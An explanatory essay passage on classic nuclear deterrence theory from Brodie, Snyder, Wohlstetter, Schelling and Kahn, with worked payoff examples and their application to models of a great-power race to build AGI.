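# Classic nuclear deterrence theory and its use in AI strategy: Brodie, Wohlstetter, Kahn, Schelling and Snyder

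## What deterrence means: Brodie in 1946 and Snyder in 1961

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected result of acting worse than that of holding back. *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (Vick, 1983) traces the idea to Thucydides, who has an envoy from Corcyra promise the Athenians that an alliance will make their enemies hesitate to attack. It became a body of theory only after 1945, when five American writers, thinking of the United States and the Soviet Union, tried to work out how atomic weapons could be useful and supplied most of the terms that governments still use. Writers on great-power rivalry over advanced AI have since borrowed their reasoning, most fully in a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would not seek AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the attempt.

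### The writers, RAND and the weapons

Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist at Yale, edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946 and wrote its best-known chapter, "Implications for Military Policy". Albert Wohlstetter's article "The Delicate Balance of Terror" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. In 1960, the physicist Herman Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* and the economist Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict*. Glenn Snyder, a political scientist at Princeton, published *Deterrence and Defense* in 1961.

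Much of this thinking took place at the RAND Corporation in California. According to Austin Long's 2008 history of deterrence research for RAND, General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces helped persuade the Douglas Aircraft Company to set up Project RAND because he wanted the military to keep its access to scientists after the war. RAND became an independent nonprofit in 1948, and through the 1950s its only client was the Air Force. Wohlstetter and Kahn worked there, and Schelling spent time there. Brodie joined after writing his 1946 chapter. The chapter had few immediate followers, and Vick dates the wide acceptance of deterrence theory to the late 1950s.

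Nuclear weapons changed a great deal between 1946 and 1961. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and only aircraft could carry it further than about 200 miles. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, after 1955 the Soviet Union began to deploy bombers that could strike the American mainland, and in October 1957 it launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket that could have carried a warhead. By 1960 both countries were fielding missiles that could reach the other in about half an hour, whereas Brodie had imagined an attack that might take a day, or a week or more. Both also had hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

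### Brodie's answer to Oppenheimer

According to *Brodie and the Bomb* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013), Brodie stopped working on sea power within days of Hiroshima and began the book. His chapter takes several premises from the previous one: a few aircraft can now destroy a city, nobody has good reason to expect a specific defense against the bomb, and the great powers are already within reach of one another. Brodie thought the bomb compressed the violence of war into days but did not make war more violent in itself, since TNT and incendiaries could wreck a city just as thoroughly.

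Some of the scientists who built the bomb concluded that military policy no longer had any point. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, called it "a weapon for aggressors" and held that surprise and terror were as intrinsic to it as the nuclei that split. Brodie's reply, which founded the theory of deterrence, was that Oppenheimer's statement tacitly assumed the attacker would not need to fear retaliation. If the attacker does need to fear it, surprise gains it very little, because it destroys its rival's cities only hours or days before losing its own.

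Brodie considered whether an attacker could avoid this. A government might evacuate its cities at the moment it struck, so that the retaliation hit them empty. Evacuating sooner would prompt the other side to do the same. Even if the timing worked, the country would still lose the physical plant on which its life depended. He concluded that no victory, even one guaranteed in advance, would be worth the losses.

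The retaliation does not have to be certain either. A good chance of it is enough, or a belief that there is a good chance: "The prediction is more important than the fact." Deterrence therefore depends on what the attacker believes. A state with ample means of striking back can fail to deter if its enemy doubts that it will use them. Kahn and Schelling later took up this problem of credibility.

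Brodie also argued that if both sides can retaliate, it makes relatively little difference which has more bombs, because a country that shoots down nine out of ten attacking planes still loses its cities. He qualified this more than people usually remember. The argument holds only when both sides can get enough bombs through, and he recognized that one side might be so superior in the air that it could fly over enemy territory almost undisturbed while keeping the enemy largely out of its own. He thought an uneven race in rockets might produce a similar gap.

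From all this he reached the sentence for which the chapter is famous. Armed forces had so far existed chiefly to win wars, and "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them," where "its" refers to the American military establishment. The first step was to guarantee that the United States could retaliate in kind. He was specific about what that required:

- a retaliatory force kept apart from the rest of the country, so that nobody diverted it to relief work in burning cities
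- bombs and carriers dispersed over many large reservations, underground where possible
- separate communications, and a commander free to act once certain that atomic bombs were falling, since the supreme command might already be dead

This is an early sketch of what strategists later called second-strike capability, though Brodie gave little attention to how an enemy might destroy such a force.

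Brodie thought war was still possible despite the bomb. In the 1930s, Hitler had exploited a deep revulsion against war, making one bloodless gain after another by threatening a war that others dreaded more than he did. Brodie thought atomic weapons might encourage similar blackmail, with a series of faits accomplis leading to the war everyone feared. The threat of retaliation could deter a direct attack on a great power but still leave weak neighbors exposed.

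### Two conditions: a known attacker and no hidden monopoly

Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. Brodie often heard the objection that the victim of an atomic attack might not know who had launched it, and he thought this "almost too preposterous to be worth answering." He allowed that the launching sites of long-range rockets might stay unknown for a while, but not the identity of the attacker. Attacks come after a period of serious and visible hostility, he argued, and in 1946 the world had only two or three powers of the first rank, so everyone knew who the main rival was. Citing the economist Jacob Viner, he added that this same lack of ambiguity made a world of two powers so dangerous. Both of his reasons depend on the politics of the time, not on the nature of the bomb. His confidence would have been much less justified if more powers had been able to attack, or if an attack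 had looked like an accident.

The other condition is that no state secretly has a monopoly on the bomb. Brodie expected the American monopoly to be brief. He worried about a later one, which could arise if the powers agreed to suppress bomb production and one of them secretly broke the agreement. That state might not be planning aggression; it might only suspect the others of cheating and want to be safe. Brodie still ranked a concealed monopoly among the most disastrous situations imaginable, and he wanted any system of control to have safeguards that were practically 100 percent effective. His concern follows from his answer to Oppenheimer. A state that alone has the bomb need not fear retaliation in kind, so in its hands the bomb really is a weapon for aggressors.

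Brodie extended this argument to a major war fought under such controls. If war broke out when neither side had bombs but both knew how to make them, they would race to build them, and the race would be uneven. Whichever side first had bombs in quantity would be strongly tempted to use them before the other caught up. On this view, the dangerous period is when one side is about to get ahead, so Brodie thought a war in which no atomic bombs were used was *more* likely if both sides had them in quantity from the start than if neither did.

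### Snyder's distinctions

Brodie used "deterrence" and "defense" much as everyone else did, without distinguishing between them. Snyder based his analysis in *Deterrence and Defense: Toward a Theory of National Security* (1961) on that distinction. He defined deterrence as discouraging an enemy from attacking by changing what the enemy expects to gain and lose, which acts on the enemy's intentions. Defense reduces one's own losses if deterrence fails, and acts on the enemy's capability to do harm. Torsvoll (2017), in a review also titled *Deterrence and Defense*, points out that the book's subtitle is slightly misleading, since the book offers a way of analyzing choices and makes few general claims about cause and effect.

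Snyder also used the word more broadly. In a passage that *Reimagining Deterrence* (De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, 2018) uses as its epigraph, he treats deterrence as the power to dissuade in general, by threatening a sanction or promising a reward, with or without military force. His 1961 book is mostly about military threats, which he sorts into two kinds.

Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker whether or not the attack succeeds, typically by a nuclear strike on the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to achieve its aim, for instance by stationing enough troops on a border that an invader expects to be stopped. Sabotaging a rival's AI project so that it fails would also be denial. Brodie had already noticed denial, without naming it, when he remarked that the difficulty of following an atomic attack with an invasion might be an added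 and perhaps decisive deterrent.

Both kinds of threat act on a calculation that Snyder attributed to the attacker, and it has four ingredients:

- the value the attacker puts on the objective
- the cost the attacker expects to suffer from each response the defender might make
- the probability of each response, including no response at all
- the chance of winning the objective under each response

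Denial mainly lowers the attacker's chance of winning, and punishment mainly raises the expected cost. In Nakao's (2019) *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, deterrence succeeds when the benefit of winning times the probability of winning, minus the cost of fighting, is less than the payoff from the status quo.

For example, suppose the status quo is worth 0 to the attacker and the prize is worth 10. The attacker estimates a 0.6 chance of taking the prize and a 0.2 chance of retaliation, which would reduce its payoff by 20. For simplicity, the chance of success is the same whether or not the defender retaliates.

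| Illustrative case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | +2 |
| Denial cuts the chance of success to 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 | −1 |
| Retaliation becomes likelier, at 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | −2 |

At the starting point the attack is worth making, but either change alone deters it. The attacker always compares attacking with the status quo, however. If it expected to lose 3 by waiting, perhaps because a rival was pulling ahead, an attack worth −1 or −2 would again look like the better choice.

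Vick works through similar sums but warns against trusting them, because the numbers are arbitrary and leaders do not decide this way. Part of the warning applies to Brodie's "good chance" of retaliation. In the sums, a severe enough punishment makes up for a small probability. If the attacker values unpunished success at 20 and puts the chance of retaliation at 0.1, the attack breaks even if retaliation would inflict a loss of 180. But Vick cites psychological research suggesting that most people treat a very small chance of a very bad outcome as no chance at all, as they do when they board an airplane. If that is right, a defender cannot rely on the severity of the punishment alone and also has to keep the perceived probability of retaliation well above zero.

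### Why nuclear weapons pulled the two apart

An army strong enough to stop an invader once served both to deter an invasion by denial and to defend the country if the invasion came anyway. To punish the enemy's homeland, a state generally had to beat the enemy's army first. As Kirkus Reviews noted in its summary of the book, Snyder thought that the long-range bomber, and then nuclear weapons, ended this arrangement. A state could now devastate a country whose army was undefeated and still advancing. Torsvoll explains that, as a result, a country may be able to resist an invasion without being able to do much damage to the invader's homeland, or may be able to do terrible damage there without being able to keep the invader out.

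The main case was Western Europe, where NATO's armies looked too weak to hold off the Soviet Union's. The alliance therefore relied on the American threat of nuclear punishment, but carrying out that threat would not have protected the Europeans. Yamashita, drawing on a paper Snyder wrote in 1959, describes how punishment and denial look different to an attacker. Punishment would do far more damage than denial, but the attacker will think it less likely, since a defender who expects to be hit in return may hesitate. The attacker can also estimate the effects of denial more easily. Snyder conceded that no sharp line separates the two. Troops who block an invasion, for example, also punish the attacker by killing its soldiers.

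Deterrence and defense can also conflict. American soldiers on the border made nuclear retaliation more believable, because an invasion would kill them, and forces able to prevent a quick seizure of territory helped as well. But beyond a certain point, about 40 NATO divisions by Yamashita's account, Snyder thought more conventional strength would suggest a wish to avoid using nuclear weapons. In the invented example, suppose the defender builds up its army and cuts the attack's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, but the attacker reads the buildup as reluctance and lowers its estimate of the chance of retaliation from 0.2 to 0.05. The attack is then worth 3 minus 1, which is +2 again, so the defender has paid for a larger army without gaining any deterrence. It has still gained some defense, which is why Snyder wanted to count the two separately.

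Whether denial or punishment deters better is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence. Nakao cites Robert Pape's work and a study by Monica Toft and Yuri Zhukov as finding denial more effective, but Pape studied coercive bombing and Toft and Zhukov studied insurgency in the North Caucasus, both very different from nuclear deterrence. In Nakao's own model, the answer depends on relative strength. A state much weaker than its rival gains almost nothing from a little more denial, because it would lose anyway, so it does best to invest only in punishment. A state roughly equal to its rival should concentrate on denial, and only a much stronger one should invest in both.

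Snyder argued that a government should choose the mix of forces that minimizes the expected damage from war plus the cost of preparing for it. The expected damage is the probability of an attack times the damage it would do. Deterrence lowers the probability and defense lowers the damage, so each additional dollar should go wherever it reduces the total most. A force that can only punish helps only by making an attack less likely, since it does nothing to limit the damage if the attack comes anyway.

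## Why the power to strike back must survive: Wohlstetter and Schelling

Brodie argued in 1946 that an attacker who must fear retaliation gains little from surprise. By the late 1950s many politicians and writers had concluded that two countries with hydrogen bombs would therefore deter each other more or less automatically. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Wohlstetter called this belief wrong and its wide acceptance "terribly dangerous". He argued that a country's nuclear forces deter an enemy only to the extent that they would still work after that enemy attacked them.

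A first strike is an attack that opens a nuclear war, usually aimed at the opponent's means of retaliation. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Wohlstetter thought the American response to Sputnik had confused the two. Washington was speeding up its missile programs to match the Soviet ones, but a missile the enemy can destroy on the ground adds nothing to retaliation. One outdated atomic bomb dropped from an obsolete plane might destroy many new jets and missiles.

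### Ten bombers and six hurdles

The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. This is plausible if the ten bombs land on Russian cities, but Wohlstetter doubted that the bombers would ever leave the ground. Even if the Air Force kept them at ten different places, in shelters strong enough to stand anywhere outside the bomb crater, he put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack at about one in a million.

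He did not show his calculation, but the figure is plausible. Ten thousand missiles allow a thousand for each bomber. If each missile has even a 1.4 percent chance of destroying its target, the chance that all thousand fail is roughly one in a million. Any bombers already in the air would then have to get through an alert air defense.

Surviving the attack is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force:

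1. It has to operate in peacetime for years, at an affordable cost and without accidents or false alarms. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles around Europe would be hard to target, but the governments there might not accept them.
2. It has to survive the attack. Bombers on ground alert deep inside a warning network had good prospects against other bombers, but poor ones against missiles, especially missiles fired from the sea.
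3. Somebody has to decide to retaliate, and the order has to get through. Submarines and airborne bombers are hard to find but also hard to reach, since the enemy can jam long-distance signals and destroy communication centers.
4. The weapons need enough fuel to reach their targets. Most American bombers of the early 1960s could not manage this without some use of overseas bases.
5. They have to get past fighters and antiaircraft missiles. The new Minuteman and Polaris missiles were small, so they could carry fewer decoys and jammers.
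6. They have to destroy the target even if people have taken shelter. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons might destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it to over a thousand.

A force has to clear all six hurdles, and the losses multiply. If four-fifths of the weapons got past each of the last five, only about a third would get past them all. Money spent on one hurdle also leaves less for the others. Dispersing bombers over more bases, for example, helps them survive, but an extra base costs the defender far more than an extra missile costs the attacker. Wohlstetter compared a squadron of heavy bombers, costing perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, with the $16 million missile that could destroy it if it had no other protection. Even allowing for missiles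 that failed or missed, he put the cost ratio at ten to one or better in the attacker's favor.

### When striking looks safer than waiting

Whether a surviving force is big enough to deter an attack depends on how the attacker weighs the risks of striking against the risks of holding back. "Deterrence is a matter of comparative risks," Wohlstetter wrote. If the Soviet Union held back, it might face a disastrous defeat in a war on its periphery or a revolt in its satellites that could spread to Russia itself, or it might fear an American attack. He also thought people used the word "extinction" too loosely. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well. If its leaders were confident of losing considerably fewer, they might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk.

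The most dangerous case is when each side could destroy the other's forces and society by firing first. Wohlstetter compared it to a gun duel in a Western, where a man's only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. He worried that some American weapons moved the world closer to this. The United States was arranging to base Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, where Soviet forces could hit them with very little warning. These missiles might be destroyed before they could be used to retaliate, but they could be used in a first strike, and Soviet planners might reasonably conclude that this was their purpose.

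### Schelling's model of mutual fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of an attack alone could start a war between two sides that both prefer peace. He included the analysis again in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks *he* is about to, and so on.

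Schelling turned this into a game with the following payoffs for each side:

| | Other side attacks | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0 | h |
| Hold back | −h | 1 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim. If both attack at once, each gets 0. As long as h is below 1, both sides prefer peace even to a successful attack. The danger comes from P, the chance that the other side attacks when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or an unsuspected preference for war.

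Attacking raises the payoff from −h to 0, a gain of h, if the other side was going to attack, but lowers it from 1 to h, a loss of 1 − h, if the other side was going to hold back. Holding back is therefore better when (1 − P)(1 − h) > Ph, which simplifies to P < 1 − h. Schelling worked out the case of h = 0.5, and the rows for 0.9 apply the same formula.

| h | P | Value of attacking | Value of holding back | Better choice |
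|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Hold back |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.10 | −0.20 | Attack |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.905 | Hold back |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.62 | Attack |

(These values leave out a side's own chance of attacking by mistake, which narrows the gap between the two choices but does not reverse it.)

When h is 0.5, peace holds as long as the chance of an irrational attack is no more than 50 percent. When h is 0.9, the limit falls to 10 percent. A successful surprise attack is then worth almost as much as peace, so a small doubt about the other side is enough to make attacking first the better choice, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

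Schelling found, to his surprise, that the risk of attack between rational players does not grow gradually as each side worries about the other's worries. He had expected that a 20 percent risk might grow to 30 or 40 percent in this way. If both sides' P is below the limit, neither has a reason to attack, each can work out that the other has none, and the risk stays where it started. If one side's P is above the limit, the other attacks in self-defense, and the unreliable side, foreseeing this, attacks as well, so the risk jumps to certainty.

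This result depends on both sides knowing the two values of P, which is a strong assumption to make about rival governments. Schelling made it deliberately, because otherwise each side would have to guess what the other is guessing, and so on without end.

If h is above 1, a successful surprise attack is better than peace, so attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, and P no longer matters. Both sides attack and get 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

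Schelling noticed that war can be avoided if surprise is uncertain enough. If an attack achieves surprise only with probability Q, its expected value falls to Qh, and peace can hold if P is below 1 − Qh. With h = 1.5 and certain surprise, war is inevitable, but if Q drops to 0.4, then Qh is 0.6 and peace can hold if P is below 0.4. A government might therefore benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business.

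### How warning systems bring the spiral back

Fear does feed on itself when warning systems are imperfect. A system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that becomes more afraid can therefore demand less evidence before it launches, rather than choosing outright between war and peace. This makes it harder to surprise but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, the danger either settles at a higher level or keeps growing. Schelling found that nervous people could produce a similar spiral, as could governments that decide by voting, if their members have different thresholds for attacking.

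Both sides would be better off with less sensitive warning systems. If the case is symmetrical, h is below 1 and both sides must have identical systems, their best bargain is to have no warning system at all. Anything short of that would be very hard to enforce, because it would depend on how much evidence a commander will insist on in an emergency, which nobody can inspect in advance.

Part of the solution is to find responses to a warning that stop short of war. Wohlstetter praised the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers took off on a serious but ambiguous warning and turned back unless they received a further order to continue. If the radio failed during a false alarm, the bombers would come home, whereas a rule of continuing unless recalled could lead a few of them to start a war. But missiles were about to replace many of the bombers, and nobody could reliably recall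 a missile.

### Why more missiles can be safer

Equal forces do not guarantee peace. Two gunfighters with identical revolvers each have a reason to shoot first, because the first shot can stop the other from firing back. Schelling called the balance stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. For retaliation, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10 percent chance of surviving one.

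He used this to examine a treaty limiting each side's missiles. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. Each time the attacker fires one missile at every target, it halves the number that survive, on average.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
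|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

To leave the defender with *fewer* than 100 missiles, the attacker has to fire slightly more than these numbers. If both sides have 200, either can nearly do this with the missiles it already has, and a handful of hidden ones would be enough to succeed. If both have 800, a side that cheated would have to build and hide about 1,600 more. In this example, a high limit is safer than a low one, and partial disarmament could make war more likely.

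Schelling called this a greatly simplified view and did not offer it as a strong argument for arms races. It assumes that each missile carries one warhead and that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least cannot see which targets it has already hit. If each missile carried three equally accurate warheads, 800 missiles would deliver as many warheads as 2,400 do under this assumption, and equality at 800 would be as unstable as equality at 200. The more general point, that what weapons can destroy and whether they can survive matter more than how many there are, holds up better.

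An accurate weapon that can destroy missiles in their shelters gives its owner a reason to strike first, but a weapon that can only destroy cities does not. Schelling therefore welcomed missile submarines on both sides. He thought the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect Soviet submarines, if only to learn how to hide its own, but that Americans should perhaps hope the search would fail.

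### The "suicide region": a race with no second strike?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that this logic breaks down in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan, who works in finance, starts from a nuclear standoff. A state is considering a first strike that would win it something worth V. The strike costs I to carry out and has probability π of disarming the rival. If it fails, the rival retaliates and does damage D. Holding back is worth 0. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

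V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose I = 10 and D = 1,000. If the strike is 90 percent likely to disarm the rival (π = 0.9), the threshold is about 122. If the rival has a good second-strike capability and π is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 9,100. Protecting the retaliatory force lowers π and so greatly raises the prize needed to justify an attack, which is Wohlstetter's argument.

For AGI, Tan redefines V as the value of AGI, I as the investment, π as the chance that the system is safe, and D as the damage to *each* state if it is not. The state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. If the winner takes everything, the other state expects −(1 − π)D, because a global catastrophe hits it too. The D term is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is therefore better whenever V is above I/π (about 11 when π is 0.9), however bad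 the catastrophe would be.

But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 122, the same figure as before. Tan calls the range between 11 and 122 the suicide region, where a state would rather go first than second even though it expects to lose by deploying.

Tan's conclusion that such states will race only partly resembles Schelling's case of h above 1. If V is 200, going first is worth 70, which is better than the 0 both states get if neither deploys, so a state is tempted to deploy even if it does not fear its rival. But 200 is outside the suicide region. Inside it, at V = 50, going first is worth −65, going second is worth −100, and mutual restraint is worth 0. Both states prefer restraint, as they do in Schelling's game when h is below 1, and doubt about the other drives them to deploy. With these payoffs, a state should wait if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying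 is below 65 percent.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that a race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, even assuming the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, Tan is too pessimistic about agreements that don't change the payoffs. Reliable information about what the rival is doing could be enough to keep both states waiting, at least until V rises above the region.

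The claim that there is no second strike also assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. Tan takes this assumption from writers such as Nick Bostrom rather than deriving it. The political scientist James Fearon disputes it in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defense against its missiles. Nobody could test such a strike realistically, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. A state that lost the race could still make invasion too dangerous for the winner.

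I find this convincing as far as invasion goes, but it does less damage to Tan's model than one might expect.

Nuclear weapons would not stop the winner from taking most of the economic gains. If the loser keeps a quarter of the value of AGI, the suicide region in the example runs from about 22 to 163, so it shifts but does not disappear. Under Tan's formula, the loser's share would have to reach about 48 percent to eliminate it. D cancels whether or not the loser can retaliate, because the catastrophe still hits both states.

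A loss that only the deploying state suffers would not cancel out. Tan suggests that states post collateral, which they would forfeit if they deployed a system without safety certification. Sabotage by a rival would also hurt only one side, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the threat of such sabotage.

Other models give shared danger a larger role. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that the second state to reach AGI still benefits from it and that each government chooses between a normal program and a faster, riskier one. When the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, states may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions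 for cooperation. The disagreement with Tan is largely about whether a state's restraint makes catastrophe less likely, which it does only if the rival also holds back rather than deploying anyway.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage both warn that a state might attack because it believes, even wrongly, that a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. Wohlstetter's answer to vulnerable bombers was to build forces that could survive an attack, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for AI in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritize resilience and the ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons over winning the race.

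## How threats become believable: Kahn and Schelling

A state whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can convincingly threaten to retaliate for it. That threat is much less useful for deterring anything smaller. If the Soviet Union, which can also retaliate, seized part of an American ally, an all-out nuclear war would destroy American cities without saving the ally. Both governments would know this in advance, so the Soviet Union would have reason to doubt an American threat to start one. This is the problem of credibility, the degree to which an opponent believes that a state would carry out its threat.

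Schelling observed that carrying out such a threat usually hurts both sides, and that the threat is meant to prevent an act, not to avenge it. Once the act has happened, carrying out the threat can no longer serve that purpose. Kahn thought this could apply even after a direct attack. In a passage that John Wohlstetter (2010) includes in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writing, Kahn argues that a president whose anger had cooled would see no way to undo the damage, and might decide that revenge made less sense than making the best of a bad situation.

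### Kahn's three types

Kahn wanted people to stop treating deterrence as a single task. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), a RAND paper, and in *On Thermonuclear War*, he divided it by what a country is trying to prevent:

- **Type I** deters a direct attack on the United States.
- **Type II** uses strategic threats to deter extreme provocations short of that, such as an invasion of Western Europe.
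- **Type III** deters lesser aggression, because the aggressor fears that the defender or others will take limited actions, military or not, that make it unprofitable. Kahn also called this tit-for-tat deterrence.

To show that a country can have Type I deterrence without Type II, Kahn imagined a crisis two or three years ahead over West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany. The United States has a first-rate Type I deterrent but has done nothing about Type II and very little to prepare for limited war. The Soviet Union gradually squeezes the city. American diplomats hint that their country will do something very violent, but they are afraid to say what, because "nothing that they could spell out would be credible." Soviet officials had already said that they would kill any soldiers the United States sent and burn any tanks, and that the rockets they had trained on American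 cities would deter Washington from all-out war. Kahn thought Moscow could probably talk Washington into a face-saving way of losing Berlin.

In this story, the American Type I deterrent works, but it prevents an attack on the United States that the Soviet Union is not planning. The Soviet Union's Type I deterrent prevents the American attack that the diplomats are hinting at. Kahn compared a country in this position to one that had signed a nonaggression treaty, with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee that it kept its word.

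Kahn did think the United States could make one strong threat over Berlin. If the Soviet Union humiliated it there, the American government would have to roughly double its defense budget, to about $100 billion a year. It would buy civil defense and large forces for limited war, and NATO would draw closer together. The Soviet Union could take the city and still end up worse off. This threat is believable because carrying it out would be expensive but not suicidal, and it fits Kahn's definition of Type III deterrence. But it only works if Americans know they can afford it, because they will never use the threat if they think doubling the budget means bankruptcy.

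### Why Kahn wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war

For Type II deterrence, Kahn argued that the United States should be able to fight a nuclear war, survive it and recover. He wanted this partly as insurance, since a war might start by accident however good the deterrent was, and partly to make threats believable. A country that expects any nuclear war to destroy it cannot convincingly threaten to start one. If civil defense and the right military forces could keep American losses low enough for the country to recover, its leaders might actually go to war over Western Europe. Kahn called this having an "alternative to peace."

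Kahn also thought limited responses depended on a believable threat of a wider war. When two countries argue over something of moderate importance, each can keep raising its threats and actions almost without limit unless something stops them. Kahn asked those who wanted to rely on limited measures alone what else would keep the enemy's reply within bounds.

Even so, he did not want to threaten general war over every provocation, because allies would have to live with the threat too. "If credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with," he wrote, and if it is not credible, allies cannot rely on it. He thought the West would need "safe-looking" limited-war forces for minor and moderate provocations in the long run.

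The weak point in this argument is whether a country can limit its losses. Kahn wanted the capability to do so only for as long as it was technically and economically possible, and he warned that under existing programs the United States might within a few years be unwilling to accept a Soviet retaliatory blow, whatever the provocation. As the Soviet force grew and became harder to destroy, his solution would become more expensive and less convincing.

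### Six qualities and the Doomsday Machine

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. In a chapter of *On Thermonuclear War* that *Air Force Magazine* excerpted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, he imagined a device that would meet most of these criteria very well. The United States would spend about $10 billion on a machine whose only function is to destroy all human life. The machine would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off.

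| Quality | How the Doomsday Machine does |
|---|---|
| Frightening | It would kill everyone on Earth. |
| Inexorable | The enemy cannot destroy it, and nobody can stop it. |
| Persuasive | The attacker cannot hope that a president will have second thoughts. |
| Cheap | It costs about a fifth of the annual defense budget that Kahn's Berlin figures imply. |
| Non-accident prone | This depends on the computer program having no errors. |
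| Controllable | It fails completely. |

Kahn said that, coding errors aside, the Doomsday Machine would seem to be the ideal Type I deterrent. He rejected it because it "kills too many people and kills them too automatically" if deterrence fails. Giving leaders a switch would not fix this. Kahn doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

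Kahn also imagined a Doomsday Machine that would respond to lesser provocations. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviet Union would then rush to build a machine and publish a list of its own. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build a Doomsday Machine.

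A milder version, the Homicide Pact Machine, would automatically destroy both countries, but not everyone else, if Type I deterrence failed. Kahn thought it had many of the same drawbacks and was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

### How a believable first strike can backfire

Kahn's answer for Type II has a serious drawback. The Soviets will believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over Western Europe only if they believe that an American first strike would leave them unable to do intolerable damage in return. That means believing that their own Type I deterrent would fail in some circumstances. A Soviet leader who sees those circumstances approaching in a crisis has a reason to strike before they arrive. The capability that makes the American threat believable therefore also produces Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

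Kahn warned that having a force that looks "trigger-happy" is the easiest way to put unintended strain on an enemy. He wrote that almost all experts on the Soviet Union agreed that the Russians might strike if they believed the United States was about to attack. He proposed protecting American forces well enough that the United States could safely wait, and relying on the enemy to know this.

That deals with only half of the problem. It removes the American motive for haste and makes a Soviet first strike less rewarding, but Soviet forces would still be vulnerable, as they must be for the Type II threat to work. Kahn thought the United States should make its enemy no more insecure than necessary, but also had to avoid making it feel too safe. Even an enemy who was fairly sure that the United States would never rationally use its weapons could not rule out that it might use them "accidentally,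 irresponsibly, or in desperation."

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling built a theory of threats on this kind of uncertainty. As a rule, he said, a state has to threaten that it *will* act, not that it *may*. If it says "may", it admits that it still has a choice, and the opponent will guess that it would rather not do something so painful. The exception is when the final decision is partly outside the state's control, because then the opponent cannot dismiss the threat just by asking what the state would prefer.

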